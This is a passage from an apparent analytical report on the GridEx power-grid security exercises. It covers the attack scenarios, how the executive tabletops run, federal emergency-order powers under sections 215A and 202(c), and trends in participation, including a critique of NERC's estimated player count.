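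In **Move 2**, local officials and the public press the utilities to start restoring power. The attackers strike again, this time setting off a vehicle bomb at a telecommunications facility.

Corran Valley can no longer operate five of its substations remotely. The control room can send people to work the switches by hand, but it has enough trained staff for only three of them. Physical security has to choose between guarding the damaged sites, where crews are working, and the undamaged ones, which the company most needs to keep running. The cyber team must find out whether the bomb caused all the lost connections, since the failures could be masking an intrusion.

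In a hypothetical exercise, the mayor calls to demand power for city hall, where the emergency managers are working, but the restoration plan puts the water-pumping station first. The legal team has to establish whether the mayor can order a change under the state's emergency laws, and the communications team has to explain the plan to someone who may not know what a transformer does. Players in GridEx VII had trouble with this kind of communication. Some government responders had no background in electricity, and even utility staff in communications and customer care were sometimes unsure how their company's response to a grid attack worked.

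**Move 3.** Protesters angry about the outages and misled by false reports begin to harass utility workers. Explosives then go off at the places where companies store and assemble equipment, destroying spares they need for repairs.

Corran Valley's repair plan assumed it had a spare transformer. Without one, the operators could run a surviving transformer above its normal limit for several hours each evening, which would restore power to more customers but shorten the transformer's life. The security manager wants to pull crews off the streets, while the control room wants them to finish the job they are on. The lawyers advise guards on what they may do about protesters standing on a public road. The communications team has to decide whether its public map of repair work, which customers like, is helping people find the crews.

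The attackers knew where the company kept its spares, and they may have learned this from stolen files. To find out, the cyber team would have to preserve the infected computers for investigators, but other departments want them wiped and back in service by the evening.

**Move 4.** The story jumps ahead one week. The attacks have stopped, but supplies are short around the world and diesel is scarce.

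Corran Valley needs diesel for repair trucks and its control center's backup generators, but hospitals and telephone companies need it too. The control room has to plan for weeks of reduced generation and may need to rotate outages among neighborhoods. The cyber team has rebuilt the control software from backups and must decide how much to test it before operators trust it with live equipment. The lawyers find that the company's contract with its transformer supplier gives it no priority over other customers. Physical security can't keep guards on double shifts indefinitely, and communications has to tell some customers that their power may be off for another month.

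The jump lets planners reach these questions within two days, but it also skips the week that would have worn the players out. They come to Move 4 after a night at home, and under a timetable like PJM's they stop at four in the afternoon. In a real attack, one shift would have to hand over a half-understood crisis to the next at midnight. Cancel, who has taken part in every GridEx, called the exercise realistic but said it "can be overwhelming". It probably reproduces the number of simultaneous problems more realistically than the fatigue of the people dealing with them.

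### SimulationDeck, the practice portal and exercise control

GridEx has used SimulationDeck, a private website that imitates news outlets and social networks, to make the false stories on social media feel real to the communications team. Planners load it with television reports, angry posts and rumors, and players can publish their replies. A press officer has to write an actual statement and watch people react to it, which is harder than telling a planner that they would issue one.

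E-ISAC also sets up an exercise copy of the online portal where utilities normally share threat information. Players use it to file reports and read warnings, much as they would in a real emergency. The separate copy keeps fictional reports out of the real portal. Trying to use it can also reveal that a player's password has expired or that the only employee with an account is away.

PJM relies more on labels. It posts exercise messages on the same public website as its real emergency notices. Figuli explained that participants select a setting that shows only drill messages, while everyone else selects one that hides them. Players therefore practise on the tool they would use in a real emergency. But an operator who forgets to change the setting could mistake a simulated emergency for a real one or, worse, miss a real one.

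In 2015, exercise control ran the exercise as a whole. GridEx VI, in 2021, had no central control. Local planners can deliver injects themselves, so the exercise can go ahead without a central team. But without one, it is harder to supply answers from organizations that aren't playing or to see several regions at once. If twenty utilities report the same malware, a central team can check whether anyone has noticed the pattern, which a planner at one utility cannot do.

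For GridEx VIII, E-ISAC planned to bring the central team back. SANS described an "exercise control cell" near Washington that would manage and monitor distributed play and collect lessons. The cell would still depend on planners for reports on each site, so it could track how information spread across the industry better than how well any one company responded.

### Late materials, uneven injects and too many emails

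Participants have complained that E-ISAC delivers exercise materials late. The delay matters because every later step depends on the core scenario, and the whole design depends on participants customizing the materials. PJM's members had to submit their injects more than ten weeks before GridEx VIII. A planner who receives the baseline list a month late has a month less to adapt it, clear it with the legal department and coordinate it with neighbors. Large utilities can assign more people to the work, but a planner at a small one is more likely to use the baseline injects unchanged, even where they don't fit, or to drop out.

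The cyber injects have been too simple for some organizations and too difficult for others. A large utility may employ analysts who want a malware sample and several hours of network records to search. If they learn only that a computer is infected, they have nothing to analyze. At a cooperative with one IT employee, searching the same records might take both days. Physical injects vary less in difficulty because staff at any organization can understand a report of a bullet hole in a transformer. E-ISAC could supply a basic and an advanced version of each cyber event, with the same consequences for the grid, so that neighboring utilities could choose different versions and still follow the same scenario.

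The exercise tools first sent participants so many notifications that they could not pick out the important ones, and later sent none, so participants had to keep checking for updates. Sending too many is arguably a fair test, because a real attack would bring a flood of messages. Sending none is harder to defend, because a player who misses an inject that the software never announced hasn't shown any weakness in the utility's plan, and the planner may not realize until afterwards why nobody responded. PJM's notification test, eight days before GridEx VIII, was a sensible precaution.

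### What changed for GridEx VIII

In the version of the 2025 scenario that Figuli outlined for PJM's members, a hostile state strikes after wildfires and a heatwave, using malware, disrupting communications and physically attacking the highest-voltage substations. Utilities would normally have sent spare crews and equipment to the areas already damaged, leaving fewer to respond to the attack. Players would also lose eDART, the online tool through which companies tell PJM which lines and plants are out of service. They would have to pass on that information some other way, probably by phone, though the phones might not work either.

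Communications also had a larger place in the objectives. E-ISAC wanted organizations to examine their primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods of communication, which are used in that order as each one fails. A control room might move from its usual data link to the telephone, then to radio and finally to satellite phones. The plan works only if the people at the other end move to the same method at the same time, so a utility can't test it properly alone.

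Drones were more dangerous in GridEx VIII than in the 2015 exercise, when players received reports of them overhead. In one GridEx VIII scenario, several drones targeted a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear plant, Utility Dive reported. A switchyard connects a plant to the grid, and a nuclear plant also draws power through it to run safety equipment. If the connection fails, the plant has to fall back on its own emergency generators.

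A security team can do little about a drone attack. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a drone like any other aircraft and rarely lets anyone bring one down. NERC's spokeswoman told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only after it has landed safely, "which is often too late". Participants also found that government agencies gave different advice about which detection equipment was legal. In December 2025, a month after the exercise, a new defense law widened the powers of state and local police to act against drones, so planners who reuse the inject in 2027 will need to change the response they expect.

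E-ISAC also changed the materials. Michael Ball, who now heads E-ISAC, said they "can be easily adapted", according to NRECA's *Co-op Participation More Than Doubles in Latest GridEx Cybersecurity Drill*. The shorter version for small utilities came with two brief scenarios, one cyber and one physical, each with a shorter list of events. Planners could use only the ready-made injects that suited them. For organizations that wanted only a discussion, E-ISAC supplied slides with notes for the discussion leader. MRO noted that utilities could also use these materials for their own drills in the years between exercises.

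Ready-made injects should help with late preparation and with cyber problems that are too hard, because planners can start from finished material and choose the difficulty. But a utility that runs only one of the short scenarios misses the hardest part of distributed play, which is dealing with decisions by one team that make another team's job harder. Its security team might only have to keep a crew away from gunmen, or its operators might only have to cope with false readings.

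## Running the executive tabletop

The executive tabletop brings together the people who would have to resolve disputes that no chief executive can settle, and they have to work out which of them could do it. Two utilities might both want the last spare transformer, or a governor and the military might disagree about whose power should come back first. Disputes within a utility, such as one between the control room and the security manager over sending a crew to a damaged substation, can be settled by someone above them in the company.

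### Who attends and how the day runs

E-ISAC invites people senior enough to commit their organization's money or staff. They include utility chief executives, leaders of the reliability coordinators, and senior US and Canadian government officials. Telecommunications companies and others that the grid depends on also attend.

The GridEx VII tabletop drew leaders from 75 organizations, according to Daily Energy Insider. If they had taken turns speaking for six hours, each would have had less than five minutes. The day therefore alternates between plenary sessions, where everyone hears the next stage of the scenario, and breakout sessions, where smaller groups discuss it. The groups then compare their answers in plenary, which can be the most useful part of the day because they may discover that two groups sent the same repair crews to different states.

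A facilitator presents the scenario, keeps time and presses people who give vague answers. If an official says the government would "support" the utilities, the facilitator can ask which department would do it, under what law, and by when. The facilitator needs enough standing to interrupt a chief executive, and should preferably have no stake in the answer.

The questions concern policy because executives would not make the technical decisions in a real attack. Operators would reroute power, and a chief executive who tried to do so would get in their way. Executives would make the decisions that operators have no authority to make, such as whether to pay a ransom, promise to pay for a neighbor's repairs or ask the president for help. Planners therefore settle the technical facts in advance. They tell executives that a transformer has failed and no spare is available, so that nobody spends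 the morning arguing that the protective equipment would have saved it.

### GridEx VII: an attack on Louisiana and Texas

The 2023 tabletop scenario was an extreme attack by a hostile state. It began when the attackers compromised key software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, while a separate incident degraded communications across large areas of the United States, according to ASIS International (2024). Control centers lost the data links they use to exchange readings.

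Control center operators can usually monitor their own equipment without those links, but they need them to monitor their neighbors' equipment. Executives would have to decide whether to reconnect to systems that might still be infected or keep operating without that information. Each company controls its own connections. A reliability coordinator can direct the utilities in its area to operate more cautiously, for example by sending less power over long lines and keeping more plants on standby. But no coordinator covers the whole country, so if these precautions leave a neighboring area short of power, the coordinators have to negotiate.

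The federal government has less authority at this stage than an executive might expect. CISA can warn utilities about the compromised software, but its binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies. Telecommunications companies decide which circuits to repair first, and they may not know which ones a control room needs most. Federal officials decide when to publicly blame a foreign government, and a utility's chief executive may have to explain an outage to customers before then, without saying who caused it.

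In the second stage, a coordinated physical and cyber attack damaged high-voltage transformers, circuit breakers and remote terminal units at substations in Louisiana and Texas. Remote terminal units send a substation's readings to the control room and carry out the control room's commands. Outages from the attack disrupted several nationally important natural gas hubs, where pipelines meet and companies trade gas.

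Many power plants burn gas, and some of the equipment that processes gas and pushes it through pipelines runs on electricity. Cutting power to that equipment can therefore shut down more power plants. This happened in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, when utilities cut power to gas facilities that were supplying generators, partly because nobody had told them which facilities were critical.

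The executives' main decision would be how to rank the gas hubs against hospitals, water systems and military bases. Utilities restore their own lines under the direction of their reliability coordinator. In most of Louisiana that is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across parts of 15 states and Manitoba. Most of Texas has a separate grid with its own operator. Neither operator controls the pipelines, and the gas industry has no reliability coordinator. Governors can set priorities for state emergency services, but Louisiana's governor has no authority over Texas. Only the federal government could impose one set of priorities on utilities in both states.

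The scenario then turned to MISO itself. Its website was defaced, criminals demanded a ransom, its backup systems appeared corrupted, and nobody could reach a critical member of its IT staff. MISO's leaders would have to decide whether to pay and whether to trust the backups enough to load them.

MISO would decide whether to pay, but it couldn't safely decide alone. The Treasury Department has warned that paying a group under US sanctions can be illegal even if the victim doesn't know who is behind the attack. If the attack came from a hostile state, the group could well be under sanctions. MISO would therefore want an answer from the Treasury and advice from the FBI, probably within hours. Even after paying, it could not be sure the criminals would keep their word or that the restored systems were clean.

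MISO would also have to decide whether to keep running its market, which normally sets prices every five minutes and determines how much power plants produce. It could suspend the market under FERC-approved rules, and utilities would then have to run their plants from agreed schedules and telephone instructions. Someone would still have to watch over the whole area. NERC's standards require reliability coordinators to have backup control centers, but a backup center would be little help if it used the same corrupted software. MISO's neighbors might be able to do some of the work if they had agreed beforehand how to do it and had access to the necessary data.

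The last stage assessed the recovery one month after the attack. By then the open questions would include who should get scarce transformers and who should pay for the damage. Companies that own spares decide whether to lend them, and may hesitate while another attack is possible. State regulators generally decide how much of a utility's repair bill its local customers should pay, while FERC oversees most wholesale charges. A chief executive who promised in the first week to spend whatever it took would need those regulators' approval to charge customers for it.

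As the scenario went on, the important decisions moved away from the people who run the grid. Reliability coordinators could handle much of the first stage under powers they use routinely. By the third stage, a grid operator needed legal advice from the Treasury, and by the fourth, utilities needed money from regulators who had no part in the emergency response. Distributed play would seldom reach these legal and financial questions, because a control room can do its job without answering them.

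### Different regions, different gaps

In the tabletop scenario for GridEx VI, held in 2021, the western grid split in two. That grid runs from British Columbia and Alberta to northern Baja California. Each half then had to balance its own generation and consumption, because power plants in one half could no longer supply customers in the other. Operators would have to match the two halves' frequencies and voltages closely before reconnecting them, or risk damaging equipment and causing another blackout.

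Such a split is plausible. In August 1996 the western grid broke into four parts, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Reliability coordinators and utilities would handle the technical work of reconnecting the two halves. Executives would have to decide how long to wait before trying, since one half might have power to spare while the other was short. They would also need Canadian officials to agree to anything that affected British Columbia or Alberta, where the U.S. government has no authority.

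The operators on each side would also have to talk to each other, which is one reason communications were such a large part of GridEx VI. Brandon Wales, a senior CISA official, told reporters that people needed to understand the minimum requirements at each location for restoring power, according to Utility Dive. A telecommunications executive can act on a list of essential circuits much more easily than on a general request to prioritize electricity.

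According to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, the GridEx VIII scenario included military threats, and NERC's report on the exercise recommended that US and Canadian defense installations work with industry on a shared understanding of the installations' electricity needs. The report also called for better communication between reliability coordinators and the ESCC. The first recommendation suggests that utilities still didn't know enough about what the military would need from them. That gap is particularly awkward because ten years earlier Congress had given the federal government a power to put the military's needs first.

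### The grid security emergency order

The power comes from section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in December 2015, two weeks after GridEx III. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the secretary of energy can order whatever measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore critical parts of the grid.

The definition in the U.S. Code covers the "occurrence or imminent danger" of certain events, so the president can act before an outage. These events include a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm that disrupts essential electronics, and a direct physical attack. The event must also seriously affect the reliability of critical infrastructure. An ice storm would not qualify, no matter how many people lost power.

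The secretary can give orders to NERC, to Regional Entities and to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure in the United States, as Utility Dive explained when the department adopted its procedures. Each order lasts at most 15 days unless the president authorizes the secretary to reissue it. In the GridEx VII scenario, an order from the first day would have had to be reissued at least once to last until the final stage.

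This power is easy to confuse with a much older emergency power under section 202(c) of the same law, which the Department of Energy uses often.

| | Section 202(c) | Section 215A |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | The Department of Energy | The president |
| Causes it covers | War, shortages, surges in demand and "other causes" | Cyber and physical attacks, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms |
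| How long an order lasts | Up to 90 days at a time if it may conflict with environmental rules | Up to 15 days at a time |
| Known use | 39 events from 2000 to October 1, 2026 | None |

The figures for section 202(c) come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, updated in October 2026. Weather caused 23 of the 39 events. Utilities and grid operators have usually asked for section 202(c) orders themselves. In September 2023, for example, the Texas grid operator got permission to run certain plants beyond their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days.

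An order under section 215A could be much less welcome. In the second stage of GridEx VII, for example, the secretary could have ordered a Louisiana utility to restore power to a military base before a gas hub. The utility might have planned to restore the hub first, because it needed the gas to restart a power plant. It would then have had to obey, object or explain why it could not comply, while repairing the damage.

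Utilities' first worry was therefore whether the department would consult them. Its rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations, commits it to try to consult the ESCC, E-ISAC, NERC, Regional Entities, grid companies and Canadian authorities before an order takes effect, but only "to the extent practicable" given the urgency. That makes consultation least certain in a fast-moving attack, when officials in Washington are also least likely to know which lines still work.

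The government has a reasonable case for keeping that exception. It may have intelligence that attackers are about to trigger malware, and it could lose the chance to respond if it first spent an hour on conference calls. The rule also includes procedures for giving people temporary access to classified information and for asking the department to clarify or reconsider an order. Those procedures help only if the right people can still reach each other, and communications were failing in both the GridEx VI and GridEx VII tabletop scenarios.

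**Liability** was a second concern. If obeying an order makes a company break a reliability standard, section 215A protects it from enforcement. The protection doesn't apply if the company carries out the order in a grossly negligent way, and it is less clear how it would apply if a customer sued in state court because the utility had cut power to its factory to supply a military base. A company's lawyers might want to study the wording before operators acted. Companies also want to know who will pay. The statute requires FERC to provide a way to recover substantial, prudent costs that a company can't recover through its usual charges, but the money may arrive long after the bills are due.

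The hardest disagreement to settle in advance is over restoration priorities. After a widespread blackout, operators start a few plants that can run without outside power, use them to start others, and reconnect customers gradually to keep the system in balance. Nuclear plants need power early for their safety equipment. A military base may be vital to national defense but depend on a line that operators can't safely energize yet. An order can change priorities only among the customers the utility is able to supply.

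Successive tabletops have come back to these problems without settling them. The 2017 tabletop was the first after Congress created the power, and the Department of Energy (2018) didn't publish its final rule until two months later, in January. After the 2019 tabletop, NERC recommended that industry and government agree on how to design and communicate orders and on protection from liability. In its 2022 report on GridEx VI, NERC still described worries about consultation, liability and conflicting priorities, and noted that no one had ever used the power.

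There is no sign that anyone has used it since. The president must promptly notify congressional committees of a declaration, so one would be hard to keep secret for long. The "energy emergency" that President Trump declared in January 2025 was a general declaration under a different law. The many emergency orders since then, including those for Winter Storm Fern, relied on section 202(c).

The simplest explanation is that no attack has been serious enough. But section 202(c) is also broad enough to cover some attacks, and it doesn't require a presidential declaration. After gunfire at a few substations, the department might well use 202(c) because its staff and the utilities already know the procedure. Section 215A would then matter most when the government wanted something the industry had not asked for, which is the situation that worries utilities most.

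A dispute in Michigan shows how such an order can go wrong. In May 2025 the department used section 202(c) to stop Consumers Energy, a utility, from closing its J.H. Campbell coal plant. Regulators and grid operators had approved the closure, which was due the following week. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes this as the first time the department had issued such an order on its own initiative. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at high prices, and losses passed $100 million within months. Several legal proceedings followed over who should pay and whether the order was justified.

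In September 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the department's order, ruling that section 202(c) is for reliability risks that need an immediate response from the department in particular. The ruling doesn't settle how courts would treat section 215A, and defending against a cyberattack is a far stronger case for emergency powers than delaying a planned closure. But the court ruled about 16 months after the department issued the order. A section 215A order issued at the same time would normally have expired more than a year before the ruling, so a utility that doubted such an order's legality would probably have to obey it before a court ruled on it.

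Routine use of section 202(c) hasn't prepared utilities for the most difficult kind of order either. The Congressional Research Service found that section 202(c) orders from 2000 to 2024 either required generators to run when needed or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. An order under section 215A might require a utility to disconnect customers it could have served, and neither the department nor the utilities have much practice with that.

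### Unclear authority and untested backups

A one-day discussion is a good way to find gaps in authority. If a facilitator asks who can tell a pipeline company to restore one customer before another, and three officials each name a different agency, they have found a gap that a control-room drill would probably have missed. Discussion also reveals missing contacts, which can be fixed with a phone number and the name of a deputy. A chief executive may know the secretary of energy, for example, but not whom to call at the Treasury about a ransom on a Saturday night.

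These gains don't last by themselves. Between the 2023 and 2025 tabletops, a new administration replaced the most senior federal officials, so executives who had learned whom to call had to start again. That is a good reason to repeat the exercise even when the legal questions haven't changed.

A discussion among executives can't establish whether their equipment works. In GridEx VII, the scenario called for MISO's backups to appear corrupted. An executive who replied that the company kept another copy offline might have been right, or might have been relying on something they heard two years earlier. To check, engineers have to load the copy onto isolated machines and see whether the software runs. They also have to time the restoration, because a backup that takes four days to restore is of little use to an operator who needs it by evening.

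People are also more cooperative around a table than they might be in a real shortage, since a company that agrees to lend a transformer in an exercise doesn't have to give one up. A federal official may in good faith promise a waiver that the department's lawyers would later refuse to sign.

The Department of Energy and E-ISAC could test grid security orders more thoroughly by putting one into distributed play. The department would write a mock order, and exercise control would send it to a few utilities on the first afternoon. Planners could then record how long the order took to reach the control room, whether the operators understood it, and whether they could physically carry it out. The utilities' lawyers would have to advise on actual wording under time pressure.

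The present timetable makes it hard to use an order that executives devise themselves, because the tabletop now starts after distributed play ends. When the two overlapped, an executive decision could in principle have reached players the same day. Now the department would have to write the order before the exercise or wait two years to test what the executives decided. Writing it beforehand seems better, because executives could then come to the tabletop knowing what happened when their own operators tried to obey it.

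## Recruiting participants and counting them

E-ISAC chooses who attends the executive tabletop, but distributed play is voluntary, so it has to persuade organizations to join. The number of organizations taking part rose through the first five exercises to 526 in 2019, fell by more than half over the next two, and partly recovered in 2025. A change in who could register probably caused some of the drop. NERC's count of individual participants jumped to more than 15,000 in 2023, but by then NERC had stopped registering players and was estimating their number.

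### Participation from 2011 to 2025

The 2011 and 2013 figures below come from NERC's 2014 report on GridEx II. They are safer to use than the figures in later charts, which may use different definitions.

| Exercise | Organizations | Change from previous exercise | Who they were, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx 2011 | About 75 | – | Industry, government, law enforcement and academia |
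| GridEx II (2013) | 234 | Roughly tripled | 115 utilities, 14 reliability coordinators or independent system operators, 8 Regional Entities, 97 others |
| GridEx III (2015) | 364 | Up 56% | – |
| GridEx IV (2017) | 450 | Up 24% | – |
| GridEx V (2019) | 526 | Up 17% | – |
| GridEx VI (2021) | 293 | Down 44% | – |
| GridEx VII (2023) | 252 | Down 14% | Included 35 electric cooperatives, but no state energy offices and no gas-only or water-only companies |
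| GridEx VIII (2025) | More than 370 | Up about 48% | Included 77 electric cooperatives |

The 2025 total is close to that of 2015 and still about 30 percent below the peak.

Even the 2014 report is not entirely consistent. In it, NERC wrote that GridEx II had twice as many participants as the first exercise, although the number of organizations had tripled. NERC may have counted people for one figure and organizations for the other.

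NERC had hoped to attract 100 organizations in 2013 and got more than twice that. It attributed the turnout partly to more active recruiting, planners who came back from 2011, and a promise that taking part carried no compliance risk. It also credited the more challenging scenario, which suggests that some utilities want a hard test.

Just under half of the organizations in 2013 were utilities. The 97 "others" included police forces and software vendors. A fall in the total could therefore mean that fewer vendors had signed up or, much more worryingly for the grid, that utilities had lost interest.

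### The registration rules changed in 2021

Before GridEx VI in 2021, E-ISAC registered both players and planners, and organizations did not have to be E-ISAC members to sign up. For GridEx VI, E-ISAC required registrants to be members and stopped requiring players to register. A police department that had registered itself in 2019 could still join a local utility's exercise in 2021, but NERC's total might no longer include it.

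The rule change could have had a large effect. If police, vendors and other affiliated organizations made up the same share of GridEx V as of GridEx II, about 41 percent, they accounted for around 218 of the 526 organizations in 2019. The total fell by 233 in 2021, so the loss of that whole group from the register would explain nearly all of the drop. The rule change probably explains less than that, because some of them surely stayed on the register and the mix in 2019 may have been different. The pandemic may also have contributed, since many utilities were still limiting who could enter their control rooms.

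Neither rule explains the further 14 percent fall in 2023, because both were already in force. In 2022, RTO Insider reported that NERC expected attendance to pick up for GridEx VII. Instead, the total of 252 was the lowest since 2013, as RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* noted.

The totals have also always mixed organizations that did very different amounts of work. In 2013 "full players" helped plan the exercise and dealt with outside organizations during it, while "monitor/respond" organizations followed the scenario and considered how it would affect them. In 2019 organizations could be active players or observers, according to HSToday's *Utilities Participation Up 200 Percent in GridEx V Cyber Physical Attack Training*. The 200 percent in that headline is probably based on a different baseline or a narrower count, because the total rose by only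 17 percent between 2017 and 2019.

APPA described the two lighter formats of 2025, GridEx-in-a-Box and the discussion slides, as participation options, so the total of more than 370 presumably includes organizations that used them. A utility that spent two days on a simulator responding to an attack would then count the same as one that talked through a set of slides.

The fairest comparison for 2025 is therefore with 2021, the first exercise under the new rules. Participation rose by about 26 percent between the two, although even this figure somewhat overstates the growth because of the lighter options.

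### How 70 survey answers became 15,000 players

NERC reported "more than 15,000 participants" in *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*, its 2024 announcement of the exercise's findings. This number was not a head count, because NERC had no register of players.

NERC's full report on the exercise shows where the number came from. Seventy organizations told the after-action survey how many players they had, and the average was about 61. NERC then multiplied that average by the number of registered organizations:

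61 × 252 ≈ 15,400

The 70 organizations that answered the survey had about 4,300 players between them. The other 11,000 or so are an estimate that assumes the 182 organizations that did not answer had as many players on average. If those organizations had averaged 20 players each, the total would have been about 7,900. They may have had fewer players than those that answered, because a planner with a large team and a year of preparation seems more likely to fill in a survey than someone who ran a small exercise between other duties.

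A single large company can also strongly affect an average of 70 answers. If one reported 1,000 players, it alone would have added about 3,600 people to the estimate.

The 15,000 estimated for 2023 and the 7,000 people reported for 2019 were counted differently, so they don't show that participation doubled. In 2019 players still had to register, and the 7,000 were people who had signed up. That figure probably missed anyone who joined in without registering, such as an operator who came on shift halfway through. The 2023 estimate covers everyone a planner chose to count as a player, registered or not.

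The break is obvious in the average number of people per organization, which was about 9 in 2013, about 13 in both 2017 and 2019, and 61 in 2023. The 2017 average uses the count in Daily Energy Insider's *More than 6,000 stakeholders participate in NERC grid security exercise*. The typical organization's team is unlikely to have grown more than fourfold in four years, though utilities may well have brought more staff than before.

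Others nevertheless repeated the estimate as fact. RTO Insider reported that individual participation had grown even though fewer organizations took part, and the water industry's security center repeated the figure of 15,000. NERC could avoid this by asking every planner for a head count before closing an organization's registration, which would take each planner a minute or two. Otherwise, it could publish the number of players that organizations reported and label the rest as an estimate.

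### Who was missing in 2023, and whom players contacted

No state energy office registered for GridEx VII. These offices help governors prepare for fuel shortages and other energy emergencies, and the last move of distributed play involved a diesel shortage. Utilities that wanted to practise asking the state for fuel would have had to ask another agency or a planner playing the energy office's role.

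No company that deals only in gas or only in water registered either. NERC's announcement nevertheless listed gas companies among the participants, and Snow (2024) said in *Cyber Resilience*, an article for the water industry's security center, that water and wastewater utilities took part. These accounts can be reconciled because some utilities sell gas or water as well as electricity and would have registered as electricity companies. A water company could also have joined a local utility's exercise as a player without registering.

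Still, few seem to have done so. In the after-action survey, 7 percent of respondents reported coordinating with water or wastewater facilities. If the 70 organizations that gave player numbers also answered this question, that is about five organizations. Snow noted that E-ISAC had wanted to involve the water sector and had written opportunities for it into the scenario, and that NERC's report called the result lower than expected.

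Respondents also said how many outside partners they had worked with. The median was two and the mean was four, which indicates that a few organizations with many partners raised the average. The median gives a better idea of a typical participant. Two partners, such as the police and the utility's reliability coordinator, is not many for a scenario that involves gunmen, malware, a telecommunications failure and angry local officials.

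A planner can play the role of a missing partner, but using only what the planner knows. Suppose an operator asks how long a water pumping station can run on its backup generator. The station's manager might know that the fuel tank is half empty. A planner at the electricity company would probably give the figure in the manual, and the players would then make a restoration plan that could leave a town without water.

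More registrations would not necessarily fix this, because the water company and the utility have to be in the same area and follow the same version of the scenario, and somebody has to write an inject that gives them a reason to talk. A reliability coordinator that already collects injects from its members could ask each utility to name one outside partner it depends on and include a real call to that partner.

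### Filling the seats at the tabletop

The 2013 tabletop had 31 participants: 14 industry executives and 17 senior U.S. officials. About 30 people associated with them watched. NERC sent the participants the scenario and sample questions well in advance so they could get to the policy problems quickly. Executives from Canadian companies attended, but NERC limited the discussion of government action to U.S. federal agencies because the exercise was the industry's first tabletop on this scale.

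NERC held that session under the rules of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a federal arrangement that let companies and officials discuss threats to infrastructure in closed meetings. Registered lobbyists could not take part. The rules gave executives some assurance that they could speak frankly about their companies' weaknesses.

The federal government ended CIPAC in 2025. Before GridEx VIII, E-ISAC's Jesse Sythe said in ArmorText's podcast episode *From Simulation to Application* that this had left the ESCC and similar councils in "a bit of a limbo state", though Sythe expected a replacement. The November tabletop went ahead, but organizers who want executives to speak candidly would do well to settle the meeting's legal status before sending invitations.

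Published attendance counts for the 2023 tabletop are inconsistent. Daily Energy Insider reported 75 organizations, but one organization can send several people or bring observers. We therefore can't use that figure to measure how much the tabletop has grown since 2013, when NERC counted participants and observers separately.

### Why organizations stay away

The most common reason is probably the work of planning. Sythe told ArmorText that some utilities can put more than 20 people on their GridEx planning teams and prepare for a year, while others have one person, who may have five other jobs in the company. For GridEx VII, E-ISAC gave them all the same "mountain of materials", and Sythe found it understandable that someone planning alone would look at it and decline. NRECA, the association of electric cooperatives, also warned its members that GridEx could be a "heavy lift" in time and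 staff.

Large utilities have a different reason to hesitate. Many run their own exercises, which can focus on a single task, such as restarting one power plant, and measure the result. Sythe described GridEx as broader and useful mainly for coordination between departments and with outsiders. A security manager who already runs two good drills a year might wonder whether GridEx is worth the extra months of planning.

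Some small utilities may also see an attack on the bulk power system as somebody else's problem. A town utility that buys all its electricity and owns only local wires can do little to repair a high-voltage substation. But it would have to decide which customers to cut off when supplies ran short, and explain the decision to them. It might also be the first to hear from a customer who had seen someone cutting a fence.

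Worry about what NERC might learn may also keep some organizations from taking part. In 2013, the promise of no compliance consequences and the chance to meet testing requirements both seem to have helped recruitment.

An organization that misses one exercise is probably more likely to miss the next. Returning planners helped GridEx grow in 2013 because they already knew how to build an event list and whom to recruit inside their companies. Planners can change jobs in the two years between exercises, so an organization that sits one out may have nobody left who has planned one, which would make the large volume of materials more daunting. This may partly explain why participation fell again in 2023, when NERC had expected it to recover.

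### How small utilities came back in 2025

E-ISAC's ready-made materials removed much of the planning. Sythe said that one person with little preparation could use the discussion slides to lead colleagues through the scenario, in person or remotely.

The trade associations then did much of the recruiting. APPA made what its vice president for security programs, Michael Coe, called "a concerted effort" to bring in members with few resources, who seldom get the chance to practise their plans. Associations have some advantages over E-ISAC in recruiting because they already know their members, can tell them what a utility of their size got out of the last exercise, and don't belong to the body that enforces the standards.

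NRECA went further and required no planning from those who only wanted to watch. NRECA's *2025 GridEx VIII* (2025) offered cooperatives three ways to take part, and the least demanding was a one-day webinar. On November 18, volunteers from member cooperatives played the staff of a fictional cooperative, Uncanny Valley REA, and responded to injects for five hours while others watched. NRECA reported that 140 people from cooperatives attended the webinar and that 86 of them stayed for an hour's discussion afterwards.

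Those 140 people were in addition to the 77 cooperatives that joined GridEx itself, up from 35 in 2023. The webinar is useful as a first step, but watching another utility respond doesn't test a cooperative's own plan or reveal that its phone number for the police is out of date. NRECA said it hoped the webinar would bring more cooperatives into GridEx in 2027. It could check whether that worked by counting how many of the cooperatives that watched in 2025 register as players for GridEx IX.

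Reliability coordinators also recruit participants. One of them, PJM, sent invitations through its system operations and dispatcher training committees in February 2025, nine months before the exercise (Figuli, 2025, *NERC GridEx VIII*). The people on those committees decide how operators spend their training time, and PJM offered continuing-education hours, so two days on GridEx could replace training the operators needed anyway. Utilities also have a practical reason to accept PJM's invitation, because their control rooms would call PJM in a real emergency.

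Small and medium-sized utilities drove the growth in 2025, according to two published accounts, but the accounts describe their contribution differently. APPA quoted E-ISAC's Michael Ball as saying that participation by these utilities had risen by 70 percent, while Utility Dive reported him as saying that they made up about 70 percent of the increase in participating organizations.

Both accounts could be true. The total rose by about 120 organizations, and 70 percent of that is 84. For 84 more small and medium-sized utilities to be a 70 percent increase, about 120 must have taken part in GridEx VII, or nearly half of all participants. That is plausible, but neither account gives the underlying numbers, and one may be a garbled version of the other. The figures for cooperatives, most of which are small, are firmer. Their number rose by 42, about a third of the total increase.

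There is less evidence about Canada. Earlier GridEx reports had recommended involving more Canadian organizations, and Ball said that more took part in 2025 but didn't say how many. Ball also told Utility Dive that E-ISAC was emphasizing how closely Canadian and U.S. operations depend on each other. That message may have persuaded some utilities to take part, and the ready-made materials would have made it easier for small Canadian ones to do so. Without a count by country, it is impossible to tell how much either helped.

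### What share of utilities takes part

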